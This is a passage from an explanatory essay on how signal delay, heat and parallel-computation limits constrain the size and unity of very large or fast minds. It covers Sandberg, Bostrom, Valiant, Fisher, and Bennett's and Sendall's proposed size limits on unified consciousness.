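*Engines of Parsimony* (2020) derives the same trade-off more generally. It finds that, when power supply and cooling are limited, the maximum rate of computation a region can sustain grows as its volume to the power 5/6 for reversible computers and 2/3 for ordinary ones. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) derives the equivalent law for a sphere, in which the rate grows as the radius to the power 5/2. If the radius grows a thousand-fold, the maximum rate per unit of volume falls to about 3% of its original value, which agrees with Sandberg's figure.

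The sizes are less certain than the ratio between them. Sandberg calculated 470 metres by assuming that the machine runs at the temperature where molecular matter melts. In his 1999 paper, he wrote that a limit of around 1,000 kelvin was more likely, and at that temperature the two radii shrink to about 3 metres and 3 kilometres.

Running slowly also helps a machine that pumps coolant through its interior. Sandberg considers a sphere with a radius of 1 kilometre in which each square metre of pipe carries away 100,000 watts. At full speed, his equation leaves about 0.5% of the volume for processors, with pipes filling the rest (he gives 0.1%, apparently because of an arithmetic error). At 3% speed, the processors fill 86%. Because they are packed much more closely, the same computation can be done over shorter distances and with less delay.

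But a large, slow machine of this kind is not automatically a single mind. At 3% speed, ticks are 32 times longer, so the region that can stay in step is 32 times wider. The whole machine, however, is 1,000 times wider, so the number of such regions rises about 32,000-fold. Sandberg concludes that the system becomes "less unified" as it grows. With ticks of 32 nanoseconds, light would take about 100,000 ticks to cross the 940-kilometre sphere. To stay in step as a whole, the machine would have to run another 100,000 times slower, and heat does not require it to slow down that much.

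A shortage of energy could give a machine mind a reason to run slowly. Sandberg's 1999 paper describes the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal that life in an ever-expanding, cooling universe could survive indefinitely by working more and more slowly on less and less energy. Sandberg also notes that this may be impossible if the expansion accelerates, as observations suggest.

### Whether size makes up for lost speed

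Another member of the mailing list asked Clark what use a giant brain would be against much faster microscopic minds if it thought only at human speed. Clark answered that it would think three million times faster than people and "astronomically deeper". That speed conflicts with his own calculation, in which a signal takes as long to cross the giant brain as to cross a human one. Its parts could be fast, but a thought that involved the whole brain would not be.

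A digital mind that slowed to a human pace would give up much of its potential speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that digital minds on 2025 hardware could think 10,000 times faster than people. The estimate allows for 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to reproduce the effect of each neural spike. Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom as saying that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that one running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

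A large mind that runs at the brain's pace loses the most speed on tasks whose steps must happen in order. At about a hundred steps a second, a calculation with a billion dependent steps takes 116 days, however large the mind. A 2 GHz chip that completes one step per cycle needs half a second. A small, fast mind would also have the advantage in any contest over reaction time.

The large mind still does far more computation overall. In the table, moving from a million-fold speed-up to human speed increases the volume by a factor of 10¹⁸ and makes each part a million times slower. If the parts are equally dense, the large mind does 10¹² times as much computation per second and can hold 10¹⁸ times as much in memory. Bostrom thinks that some problems have so many interdependent parts that no loosely organised group could solve them piece by piece, and a single mind of this size might be able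 to hold such a problem all at once.

The matter in a dwarf planet could instead make up a huge number of small, fast minds, so the large mind has to do better than all of them together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group of slower ones can, since it avoids the overhead of dividing up the work and communicating. This is a good argument for speed when the total computation is equal, but it doesn't apply when the slow mind has 10¹² times more.

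The value of the extra computation is hard to estimate. In the discussion under the post, Phil Goetz said he had used four lists of significant advances to measure the output of science and technology, and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total output would have stayed flat. He blamed poor organisation, saying that researchers can't absorb most of what others produce. Other readers thought the easy discoveries had run out. One who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each experiment in the field had to be much harder than the last.

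If Goetz is right, a mind with fast, high-capacity links between its parts might avoid the problem, because it would not depend on separate people reading each other's papers. On the other readers' view, the large mind would face the same diminishing returns as everyone else, and 10¹² times more computation would give it a much smaller advantage.

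## The view that long delays matter little if distant parts rarely need to talk

Processors on opposite sides of a dwarf planet would lose very little time to signal delay if each had several seconds of its own work to do between messages. On this view, the time a system loses depends on how the delay compares with the interval between messages, so the delay ratio, which compares the delay with the length of a tick, is the wrong measure.

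### Fast modules and slow coordinators

In 1999, Sandberg argued that people can react quickly, even though their brains as a whole are so slow, because the brain is modular. Low-level systems do most of the basic processing and often manage perception and behaviour on their own. Slower, higher-level systems, each made up of many low-level ones, regulate them when necessary. He conjectured that a much larger mind could work the same way with more levels. Its top level would be very slow, but this would do little harm because lower levels would do most of the work, and it would seem to the top level that it was acting in real time.

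*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies the idea to computers. A large system can consist of subsystems that each stay in step internally and communicate with one another on slower timescales. The paper also uses this idea to respond to the view that a very fast civilisation would lose interest in an outside world that seemed frozen. The civilisation as a whole could be slow enough to find the pace of the universe convenient, even if its individual members did not.

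Sandberg's evidence that such a mind would stay unified comes from people. The conscious mind regularly takes credit for actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before it was aware of them. Patients also still feel like a single mind after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves. This is good evidence that a mind can feel and act like a unit without every part being up to date, but weaker evidence that the parts share what they know. In laboratory tests, many of these patients cannot name an object whose image reaches only the right hemisphere, though they can pick it out with the left hand. A brain also has a delay ratio near 1, so extending the argument to a ratio of 100 million remains a conjecture, as Sandberg says.

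Engineers already rely on the same structure. Markov (2014) writes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that a clock cycle is now far too short for a signal to cross an entire chip, because wires have become slower relative to the components they connect. A modern chip therefore works as a set of regions that mostly use nearby data. In *The Impact of Communication Locality on Large-scale Multiprocessor Performance*, Johnson (1992) considered it inevitable that designers of machines with many processors would try to keep communication local once some processors were much further apart than others.

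### How much time a part spends waiting

Suppose a part works for a time W, then asks a distant part for something and can do nothing until the answer arrives after a round trip of L. Each repetition lasts W + L, so the fraction of time it wastes is

L / (W + L)

A round trip to the far side of the Earth takes 200 milliseconds in fibre. If a part works for 20 seconds before each exchange, it spends 0.2/20.2 of its time waiting, or about 1%, even though a 2 GHz chip could complete 400 million cycles during each wait. If the part could work for only 200 milliseconds at a time, it would spend half its time waiting.

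The length of the tick drops out of this formula only if the interval between exchanges is fixed in seconds. Often the task fixes the number of steps instead. If a part runs for N ticks between exchanges and a round trip lasts S ticks, the wasted fraction of time is S / (N + S), so the delay ratio still matters, but only relative to N. In the example, S is 400 million and N is 40 billion, so the waste is about 1%. If the chip becomes 100 times faster and still needs an exchange every 40 billion steps, the interval shrinks to 0.2 seconds, the waste rises to 50%, and the chip does only about 50 times as much work.

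The table gives the interval between exchanges that keeps waiting down to 10% or 1% of a part's time. It again assumes a 2 GHz clock and signals sent through fibre, except for the signal to the Moon, which travels through space.

| Span | Round trip | Interval for 10% waste | Interval for 1% waste | Cycles of work in the 1% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack | 20 ns | 0.18 µs | 2 µs | 4,000 |
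| Data centre | 10 µs | 90 µs | 1 ms | 2 million |
| Continent | 40 ms | 0.36 s | 4 s | 8 billion |
| Far side of the Earth | 200 ms | 1.8 s | 20 s | 40 billion |
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 s | 23 s | 4.3 minutes | 510 billion |

A planet-wide hierarchy of the kind Sandberg describes could therefore exchange data within a rack every few microseconds, within a building every millisecond and between continents every 20 seconds, and lose little time to delays at any level. Engineers who train one AI model across distant sites rely on the same principle. But a mind sped up 10,000 times would experience those 20 seconds as 2.3 days, and one sped up a million times would experience them as almost eight months, so each part would need that much independent thinking to do between exchanges.

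### Valiant's model

The waiting formula leaves out the time it takes to send the data. Valiant (1990), in *A Bridging Model for Parallel Computation*, included both waiting time and sending time in his bulk-synchronous parallel model. He wanted software writers and hardware designers to share a standard, as they do with the design of the ordinary sequential computer.

Each component of the machine has a processor and its own memory. A router carries messages between the components, and the machine can synchronise them at regular intervals. A computation is a series of "supersteps", in which each component works on data it held when the superstep began, and sends and receives messages. At the end of each interval, the machine checks whether all the components have finished. If they have, the next superstep begins. Otherwise, they continue for another interval.

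If no component sends or receives more than h messages, Valiant counts gh + s units of time for the communication. Here g is the time per message when the router is working continuously, so it reflects bandwidth, and s is the latency, or start-up time. He assumes h is large enough that gh is at least s. He can then drop s and double g, which overstates the communication time by at most a factor of two.

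Programmers now usually write the cost of a whole superstep as

w + gh + l

where w is the longest time that any component spends on its own work and l is the time it takes to synchronise them all. MulticoreBSP's *BSP model*, a page from the makers of a software library, describes any such machine with only four numbers: g, l, the number of processors and their speed.

For example, let w be 20 seconds and l be 200 milliseconds. If each part sends and receives a gigabyte per superstep over a link of 100 gigabits per second, gh is 0.08 seconds, and communication takes up 1.4% of the total time. If it sends and receives 100 gigabytes, gh is 8 seconds and the share rises to 29%, of which signal delay accounts for less than one percentage point. Parts that communicate rarely may have a lot to send when they do, so bandwidth can still limit a system in which delay matters little.

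According to Valiant, the hardware sets a minimum interval between synchronisations, while the software sets a maximum, because each processor needs enough work to fill the interval without waiting for results from others. He calls the spare work "parallel slackness". A programmer writes for v imaginary processors, and the machine has a smaller number, p, of real ones, so each real processor has v/p streams of work and can switch to another whenever one has to wait.

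Suppose a 2 GHz chip needs a value from the other end of a 1-kilometre building after every 100 cycles of work. With a single stream of instructions, it waits 20,000 cycles for each value and is idle 99.5% of the time. With about 200 independent streams, it stays busy, because the first stream's value has arrived by the time the chip returns to that stream. If the value comes from the far side of the Earth, the chip needs 4 million streams to stay busy.

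Slack also spreads the load more evenly. If p processors each send one request to a randomly chosen memory unit, some units get several requests and others get none, and all the processors have to wait for the busiest unit. Valiant shows that with p log₂ p requests, the busiest unit very probably gets no more than about three times the average. For a million processors, this takes only 20 streams each, far fewer than are needed to hide a delay across the planet.

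The problem itself has to contain the slack. Valiant thought the prospects for automatically turning an ordinary sequential program into an efficient parallel one were "bleak". He also warned that as a machine grows, its designers have to increase spending on communication faster than on computation to keep g low.

### Work that cannot be divided

Some problems have very little slack. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra processors can achieve. If a proportion P of a program can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, then N processors finish it faster by a factor of

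1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

As N increases, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − P). In Saylor Academy's example, a program that is 95% parallel can never run more than 20 times faster. It runs 16.8 times faster on a hundred processors and 19.6 times faster on a thousand. The law leaves out signal delay, so the same program spread over a planet would speed up less.

In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) was sceptical of machines with many processors partly because of how data moves. He pointed out that scientific simulations on a grid often sweep along one axis and then another. If the processors have fixed positions relative to each other, every point in storage must be rearranged between sweeps.

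*A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) gives a related limit, which it credits to the computer scientist Charles Leiserson. However many processors there are, a program takes at least as long as its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Delay makes this minimum time much longer if the chain passes back and forth between distant places. A thousand steps take a 2 GHz chip half a microsecond, but they take 100 seconds if each step has to happen on the opposite side of the Earth from the last. Doing other work in the meantime doesn't shorten the chain.

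One answer to Amdahl is to increase the size of the problem along with the machine. Gustafson's law, published in 1988, assumes that the parallel work grows in proportion to the number of processors. If a thousand processors spend 5% of their time on sequential work and 95% on parallel work, a single processor would need about 950 times as long to do all of it. Markov gives web search as an example, since a larger machine can search more pages in the same time. This helps a large mind think about more things at once, but not finish a particular chain of reasoning sooner.

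### Limits from the speed of light

Gustafson's law assumes that a thousand processors can do a thousand times the parallel work. Two results published in 1988 show that this fails for large enough machines, because signals have limited speed and processors take up space. Both conditions are necessary, as *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) explains. If processors could be arbitrarily small, infinitely many would fit close to a central server, and if signals had no speed limit, the distance would not matter.

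Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, considered a problem with I inputs, K outputs and T computations on a machine that fills d dimensions of space. He proved that the time t must be at least a constant multiple of the largest of

I^(1/d), K^(1/d) and T^(1/(d+1))

The last term follows from a simple argument. In time t, signals can reach the answer only from within a distance proportional to t. That region holds a number of processors proportional to t^d, and each can perform a number of steps proportional to t, so together they perform at most a constant times t^(d+1) steps. In three dimensions, the time therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of steps. The constant aside, a task of 10²⁴ steps takes at least a million ticks, even on a machine with unlimited processors. On a flat chip, the root is a cube root and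 the minimum is 100 million ticks. (Markov gives these two roots correctly, though his general formula has d − 1 where it should have d + 1.)

Fisher applied the result to the standard method of multiplying two tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. This takes about n³ steps, so in three dimensions the time is at least proportional to n^(3/4). In models that ignore distance, the same multiplication can take time proportional to log n. For n = 10,000, n^(3/4) is 1,000 and log₂ n is about 13. Markov reviewed many physical limits on computers and found most of them too loose to matter in practice, but he thought this one was reasonably tight.

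The computer scientist Paul Vitányi's *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers* (*SIAM Journal on Computing*, 1988) approaches the problem through wiring. In the 1987 report version, he starts from the fact that N processors of equal size take up at least as much room as a sphere whose radius grows with the cube root of N. Some people had suggested that a machine could solve very hard problems quickly by giving each possible solution its own processor. With 2⁹⁰ possibilities, a signal would take more than 500 million times as long to cross the sphere's radius as to cross one processor.

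Vitányi's main theorem gives a minimum for the average wire length in a network. At most an eighth of the processors can be within half the sphere's radius of any given processor, so most pairs are far apart. In a symmetric network where messages need only a few hops, the average wire must therefore be long. One popular design of the time linked 2ⁿ processors so that any two were at most n hops apart. With a trillion processors (n = 40), its average wire has to be more than 50 processor diameters long. The proof does not assume that wires take up space, so it also applies to optical links.

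In a mesh, by contrast, each processor connects only to its neighbours, so the wires stay short however large the machine becomes. Vitányi thought meshes might be the ultimate solution for very large computers. Messages between distant processors must pass through many others, so a mesh works best when most communication is local. The theorem thus gives some support to Sandberg's hierarchy. The human cortex also has many more short connections than long ones.

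In *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, Prada and Mali (2025) argue that Fisher's limit is too low when a computation needs all n bits of its input to be present at once. The bits have to enter through the surface of the region doing the computing, and surface grows more slowly than volume. In three dimensions, the time must therefore be at least proportional to the square root of n rather than the cube root. For a trillion bits, the square root is a million and the cube root is 10,000. A mind that already holds most of what it needs in memory would often avoid this limit.

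Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024) modelled several large systems, including the supercomputers Frontier and Fugaku, in *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*. They found that two standard tasks are rapidly approaching the point where the speed of light limits even denser machines. One is the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies and in which every output depends on every input. The other is the conjugate gradient method for solving large sets of equations, which regularly adds up numbers from across the whole machine.

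### Where the limits apply

Defenders of this view reply that all these results limit particular tasks, and a mind does many. A planet-wide mind that needs a Fourier transform can run it inside one building, where the round trip takes microseconds, while the rest of the planet does something else. The time for the long chain of a thousand steps drops back to half a microsecond if one chip does all of it.

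Fisher's argument also shows how far away a processor can be and still help with a task that has a deadline. Since the question has to reach the processor and the answer has to come back, only processors within 100 kilometres of fibre can contribute if the deadline is one millisecond, while every computer on Earth can if it is one second. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* treats the ratio of crossing time to step time as a measure of how parallel a computer is, and does not suggest that a high ratio makes it less of a single machine. It recommends spreading a computer out for work that divides easily or needs a lot of memory, and concentrating it for work that must be done in sequence.

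This reply is convincing for tasks that fit inside one module or split easily between several, but it fails for problems that are too large for any single module and whose pieces depend closely on one another. Bostrom expected a single vast mind to have its main advantage on problems with many interdependent parts, and long delays often slow these problems down most. The mind could still work on them, but signals could make only about five round trips a second between opposite sides of the Earth.

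Nobody knows how much of thinking can be done with little communication between distant parts. Programmers can sometimes find a new method that communicates less, as they have for many scientific calculations. But most complexity theorists believe that some problems which a sequential computer solves efficiently have no fast parallel solution, even on an idealised machine without signal delays. Markov notes that no one has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NC.

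### Acting on old information

Spare work keeps the processors busy during a delay but does not update their information. In Valiant's model, a component computes only with data it had when the superstep began, so it cannot respond to events elsewhere until the next superstep. If a part exchanges data with the far side of the Earth every 20 seconds, the data is 0.1 seconds old when it arrives, and the part uses it for the next 20 seconds.

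A part that exchanges information more often has fresher information but spends more of its time waiting. If it works for 1.8 seconds between exchanges, its information is at most 1.9 seconds old while it works, and it waits 10% of the time. If it works for 0.2 seconds between exchanges, its information is at most 0.3 seconds old, but it waits half the time.

Distant parts can keep their goals, long-term plans and general knowledge nearly identical through occasional exchanges, because these change slowly. The parts will often disagree about things that change quickly, such as the current state of a conversation or the price of a share. Two parts might also each spend the last of a common budget because neither has heard from the other. A designer can prevent this by giving every part its own share of the money, but then one part may run out while another has money left unused. Giving one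 part sole authority over spending also prevents it, but the other parts then have to wait for permission.

A mind of this kind can therefore pursue a single purpose, but its parts will not agree from moment to moment about what is happening. At a high speed-up, a single purpose is also harder to maintain. If 20 seconds seem like eight months, each part can learn a great deal and revise its plans before it next hears from the others. The mind would then have to exchange data between its parts more often and wait more, or let their plans diverge for a while and reconcile them afterwards.

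## The view that a unified mind must exchange signals within a short window

Some writers on consciousness think that the parts of one experience must affect each other within a fraction of a second, which would limit the size of a unified mind. This limit concerns only unity of experience, so a machine that exceeded it could still be intelligent, and its parts could still share what they know. For example, a planet-wide mind whose parts exchange data every 20 seconds might pursue a single purpose without having a single experience.

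Michael Timothy Bennett, of the Australian National University, developed the most detailed version of this view. He distinguished Chord from Arpeggio in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, which the AI research society AAAI published in its symposium proceedings in May 2026. He derived the size limit in the preprint *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*.

### Chord and Arpeggio

Experiments on perception suggest that the integration window lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the task. Bennett asks what has to happen within that window.

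Bennett treats a moment of experience as a list of ingredients, each of which is a physical fact, such as a certain group of neurons being in a certain state. Suppose that seeing a red ball has two ingredients, one for the colour and one for the shape. If the first is true from 0 to 5 milliseconds and the second from 10 to 15, a 20-millisecond window contains both. That satisfies Arpeggio but not Chord, because they are never both true at the same instant. Bennett calls this mismatch the Temporal Gap.

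If each ingredient, once true, stays true until the window ends, they are all true together at the end, so any system that satisfies Arpeggio also satisfies Chord. But some systems can keep only a few ingredients active at a time. Bennett calls this maximum the system's concurrency capacity. If an experience needs more ingredients than that to be active together, the system can run through all of them in turn but never has them all at once, so it can satisfy Arpeggio but not Chord.

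These results are sound, but they only show that the two requirements differ, not which one a conscious mind has to meet.

### From a time limit to a size limit

Chord limits a mind's size by requiring that the places holding the ingredients be able to influence each other before the window closes. Bennett takes this to mean that signals must have time for a full round trip. Chord's other requirement, a shared instant, does not limit size by itself, since distant clocks can strike together without exchanging signals. Bennett requires an exchange because two distant neurons could be in the right states at the same time by coincidence, and he does not think a coincidence could make them parts of one experience.

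The derivation is short. If a round trip between two linked parts has to fit into a window of length θ, at least one direction takes θ/2 or less. Signals travel no faster than v, so the two parts are at most vθ/2 apart. If the most distant parts of the system are h links apart, its diameter D is at most h times that distance. Bennett writes this as

D ≤ κ × v × θ

where κ is h/2. If every part exchanges signals directly with every other, h is 1 and κ is 1/2. If they all exchange signals only with a central hub, h is 2 and κ is 1.

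In his worked example, the window is 20 milliseconds and signals travel at 10 metres per second, which limits the diameter to 20 centimetres with a hub and 10 centimetres with all-to-all exchange. He gives the human brain a diameter of about 15 centimetres, so it meets only the hub limit. With the 50-millisecond window he uses elsewhere in the preprint, the limits rise to 50 and 25 centimetres, and the brain meets both. The human brain is therefore consistent with the formula for some reasonable inputs, but it is not a strong test of it. Bennett's reanalysis of the fibres that join the two halves of primate brains doesn't test the formula either, because it estimates the shortest window a brain could use.

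Light in glass fibre travels about 20 million times faster than the signals in his example. The table gives the largest diameter the formula allows at fibre speed. Its last two rows are for windows a thousand and a million times shorter than 20 milliseconds.

| Window | Largest diameter with a hub | Largest diameter with all-to-all exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 100,000 km | 50,000 km |
| 100 ms | 20,000 km | 10,000 km |
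| 20 ms | 4,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 20 µs | 4 km | 2 km |
| 20 ns | 4 m | 2 m |

A mind with parts all over the Earth's surface could not achieve the hub figures. Wherever the hub was, some part would be on the opposite side of the planet, and a signal would take 200 milliseconds to get there and back. A planet-wide mind therefore needs a window of at least 200 milliseconds, with or without a hub.

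The formula also allows systems with many links to be too large. In a chain of 11 parts that each exchange signals only with their neighbours, the ends are 10 links apart, so κ is 5 and a 20-millisecond window allows a length of 20,000 kilometres. But a signal would take 100 milliseconds to travel from one end to the other, so the ends could not affect each other during the moment they were supposed to share. With enough links, the formula would allow a chain of any length. Even in a system with a hub, built to the maximum diameter, a signal takes the whole window to get from one edge to the other, which leaves no time for a reply. If the parts of an experience must constrain each other, the all-to-all figures seem to fit the argument better.

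Bennett also checked whether random delays would change the limit much. In his model, between 10 and 80 parts sit evenly spaced on a circle. Each message takes its normal travel time plus a random extra delay that averages between 0 and 2% of the window. The model counts a moment as integrated only if every required round trip finishes within the window. Almost every moment is integrated when the circle is small, but the share drops steeply as the diameter approaches the limit. The diameter at which half of the moments are integrated was between 0.864 and 1.000 times vθ with a hub, where the formula gives 1, and between 0.413 and 0.500 times vθ with all-to-all exchange, where it gives 0.5.

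Modest random delays lower the limit by at most about 17%. The preprint overstates this result by describing it as confirmation that minds fragment at the predicted size. The model uses the formula's own rule to determine whether a moment is integrated, so it can't provide evidence that the rule is right.

### Sendall's persistence condition

Jonathon Sendall, a philosopher at the Open University, argues for a similar limit in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, which is mainly about black holes. Nothing that has fallen past a black hole's event horizon can send a signal back out, so if part of a mind were inside, that part could not reply to the parts outside.

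Sendall asks what follows for theories on which consciousness requires two-way exchange, though he does not claim that it does. He includes integrated information theory and global workspace theory among these theories. (On global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.) He defines the kernel as the smallest group of parts that meets a theory's own standard for unity and in which every part can influence every other. His persistence condition is that the longest round trip between any two parts of the kernel must fit within the window, τ.

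Sendall concludes from this that no unified system can have a diameter greater than c × τ, where c is the speed of light. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, he gives the limit as 10⁷ to 10⁸ metres. The exact values are 30,000 and 150,000 kilometres, and the lower one is the size Sandberg estimated in 1999 for a human-like mind. But Sendall defines his condition by the round trip, so light has to cover the distance twice, and the limit should be half as large, between 15,000 and 75,000 kilometres.

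The correction barely changes the order of magnitude, but it affects his comment that the ceiling is "far larger than any terrestrial system". The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so at 100 milliseconds the corrected ceiling is only slightly larger than the planet, even for signals that travel straight through it. A planet-wide network using fibre laid around the surface would meet the condition at 500 milliseconds but not at 100. A system that reached the Moon would fail at both, since the round trip takes 2.6 seconds.

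Sendall's condition is stricter than Bennett's because it applies to every pair of parts, however many links lie between them. It also avoids a problem that special relativity raises for Chord, which is that observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant. For two places 4,000 kilometres apart, an observer on a satellite moving at 7.5 kilometres per second along the line between them would disagree with one on the ground by about a third of a microsecond. That makes no practical difference to ingredients that last for milliseconds, but it is more than 600 cycles of a 2 GHz chip. Sendall's round trips avoid this problem because a single clock at the starting point can time each one.

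When a system fails Sendall's condition, its parts can all go on working normally. He calls this a coherence timeout, to distinguish it from physical damage. Smaller groups within the system might still pass, and if a theory counts each such group as a subject, one large mind would become several smaller ones. Bennett draws a similar conclusion about people whose brains are linked to computers. A link with a round trip of 10 milliseconds could fit inside a window of 20 to 50 milliseconds. If the computer were far away on a slow network, there would be what he calls "a bigger committee", or two minds taking turns.

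### AI in a data centre

Bennett applies his argument to a language model running on a cluster of machines roughly 100 metres across. Light in fibre crosses that distance in 0.5 microseconds, which is 1/40,000 of a 20-millisecond window, so the cluster is far below the size limit. With all-to-all exchange, a mind of this size would reach the limit only if its window were about 1 microsecond, or 20,000 times shorter. In practice it would reach the limit at a somewhat longer window, because switches add delay and round trips between machines in a data centre typically take microseconds.

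He thinks the requirement for a shared instant could rule out a unified experience here. The chips work through a model's calculations in stages, updating only a fraction of its values in any one clock cycle. If an experience needed more ingredients than the chips can update together, the system could not satisfy Chord, however short its cables are, though it could still satisfy Arpeggio.

This argument depends on counting a value as an ingredient only while a chip is updating it, but computers also store their results. A processor that calculates a thousand values one after another and writes each to memory has all thousand in memory when it finishes. Bennett's own result about lasting ingredients implies that they are then all true together. For brains, he counts membrane voltages and synaptic states as possible ingredients, as well as spikes. A membrane voltage is a stored charge that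 outlasts the input that caused it, and many memory chips also store data as charge.

Bennett could reply that values in memory do nothing to each other until a processor reads them, whereas he wrote in an earlier paper that consciousness requires each ingredient to act on the others at the same time. This might justify treating the two cases differently, but it comes from his wider theory of consciousness, not from the theorem about concurrency. He also accepts that real machines are not perfectly sequential and that someone would have to work out which physical scale of simultaneous activity matters. An AI chip carries out thousands of operations per cycle, and nobody knows how many an experience would need. More chips can carry out more operations at once, so a larger machine would satisfy this part of Chord more easily, although exchanging signals within the window would be harder.

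### The window of a fast mind

Neither formula depends on the length of a clock cycle. A machine with a 2 GHz clock and a 20-millisecond window completes 40 million cycles in each window, yet it can still be 4,000 kilometres across under Bennett's formula. A mind with faster parts therefore has to be smaller only if its window also gets shorter.

There is some reason to expect that the window would shrink as a mind sped up. Bennett argues that the mechanism that binds the ingredients together sets a system's window. In a brain, this mechanism might be loops of signals between areas, or the period of a shared rhythm. A machine that copied all of a brain's processes and ran them a million times faster would also speed up these loops and rhythms, so its window would be 20 nanoseconds. It could then be at most 4 metres across with a hub, or 2 metres without one. That is close to the 1 metre that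 follows from Bostrom's figures for the same speed-up.

But a designer could copy different processes at different speeds, giving the machine fast local processors and a slow loop that connects them all. Its window would then have to be long enough for its most distant parts to exchange signals. Bennett also limits the window to the lifetime of the shortest-lived ingredient in systems that rely on lasting ingredients to produce a shared instant. He estimates that the states of the human cortex last 10 to 100 milliseconds. Computer memory can hold a value for as long as its owner wants, so this limit would not stop a machine from having a long window.

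The drawback is that the contents of the experience can't change much while the window is open. Someone who thought a million times faster than a normal person would experience 20 milliseconds as about five and a half hours. If that mind's experience as a whole had a 20-millisecond window, each moment would last through hours of its local thinking. A planet-wide mind with a 200-millisecond signal round trip could have at most five separate unified moments a second, however fast its processors were.

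Bennett's discussion of ant colonies involves the same trade-off. Signals cross a colony at about an ant's walking speed, on the order of a centimetre per second, so they take about 17 minutes to cover 10 metres. This rules out a colony-wide experience made of ingredients that last milliseconds. But ingredients such as scent trails can last hours, and with a window of 10,000 seconds the formula allows a diameter of 100 metres. Bennett still doubts that colonies are conscious, because he is not sure that statistical properties of a whole colony can count as ingredients. The size limit, however, excludes neither colonies nor a vast machine with very slow experiences.

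### How good the evidence for Chord is

Bennett supports Chord with experiments on people. In masking experiments, a second image appears so soon after the first that viewers sometimes miss the first. Fast electrical rhythms in widely separated parts of the cortex briefly line up when viewers notice the first image. When they miss it, the rhythms within each area can be just as strong, but they don't line up in the same way. In another experiment, a magnetic pulse to the brain during deep sleep caused a strong response in the area beneath it, but the response did not spread to other areas as it does when people are awake. A measure of how widely and intricately such responses spread also tracks people's level of consciousness under anaesthesia and after brain injuries.

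This is good evidence that human consciousness goes with coordination between distant parts of the brain, but weaker evidence for a shared instant. The sleep experiment involves signals failing to travel, so it supports the need for exchange more than the need for simultaneity. The masking results come closer to supporting simultaneity, but rhythms can line up without every ingredient of an experience being true at once. Testing that directly would require knowing what the ingredients are. Bennett accepts that the findings do not prove Chord and treats it as a working hypothesis.

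He also argues that Arpeggio is too permissive. Given a long enough window, each ingredient is likely to occur somewhere in a river, a weather system or even an old rock, so all of these might count as conscious. His own theory excludes them because it also requires a conscious system to be able to distinguish the effects of its own actions from other events. Anyone who accepts this requirement can adopt Arpeggio without counting such things as conscious.

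On an intermediate view, the parts must exchange signals within the window but need not share an instant. The size limit would be the same, because Bennett derives it from the round trip alone. The limit therefore holds even if he is wrong about simultaneity. It does require that the parts exchange signals within the window, and his argument from coincidence does not establish that they must. Two parts that exchanged signals a minute ago and have followed a common plan ever since are not in matching states by coincidence.

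Bennett proposes testing the limit by estimating D, v and θ for moments that seem unified and checking whether D is ever too large. He has tried the procedure only on simulated data, where it produced no false refutations in 2,500 runs with systems exactly at the limit. Applying it to a real system would require a measurable sign that a unified experience has occurred. Researchers can rely on people's reports, but they have no agreed sign for machines.

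### Whether there is an instant of consciousness

Other philosophers deny that an experience occurs at a precise moment. In *Time and the observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argue against the idea of what they call the Cartesian Theater, a place in the brain where everything comes together for the mind to observe. Different areas detect colour, shape and movement at different times, and the brain never gathers the results in one place. They instead propose a Multiple Drafts model, in which many processes revise partial accounts of events in parallel, with no official version.

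Their main example is an experiment in which a red spot flashed on a screen and a green spot flashed in a different position 200 milliseconds later. People reported a single spot that moved and changed from red to green halfway across. The brain had no information about the green spot before the second flash, so it must have produced the change of colour afterwards. One explanation is that the brain delays the experience, adds the movement and only then makes the result conscious. Another is that people are briefly conscious of a still red spot, and the brain then replaces their memory of it.

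Reaction times do not settle which of these explanations is right. People told to press a button as soon as they see red respond about as quickly whether or not a green spot follows, which suggests that they were conscious of the red spot straight away. But a supporter of the first explanation can say that the brain started the button press before the person was conscious of anything. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that no evidence, including the subject's own introspection, could separate the two explanations, and that over intervals of a few hundred milliseconds, any choice of a moment when the experience happened "has to be arbitrary".

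If this is right, there may be no single window to put into Bennett's formula. According to the same paper, people can no longer tell which of two events came first once the gap between them shrinks to about 50 milliseconds, although the figure varies with the conditions. Yet people can easily tell apart sounds that differ only in the order of their two components, even when the components are much closer together than that. The brain apparently uses different timescales for different judgements.

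Dennett and Kinsbourne also consider the idea that a content becomes conscious when activity across much of the cortex passes some threshold, which would happen at a definite time that scientists could measure. They reply that this timing would not determine the order in which a person experiences events unless the brain could detect it too. The same reply weakens the case for Chord, since an instant at which all the ingredients were true might make no difference to anything the system did or reported. It does not refute Chord, because their stated conclusion is only about how people experience time, and Bennett asks whether the ingredients form one experience at all.

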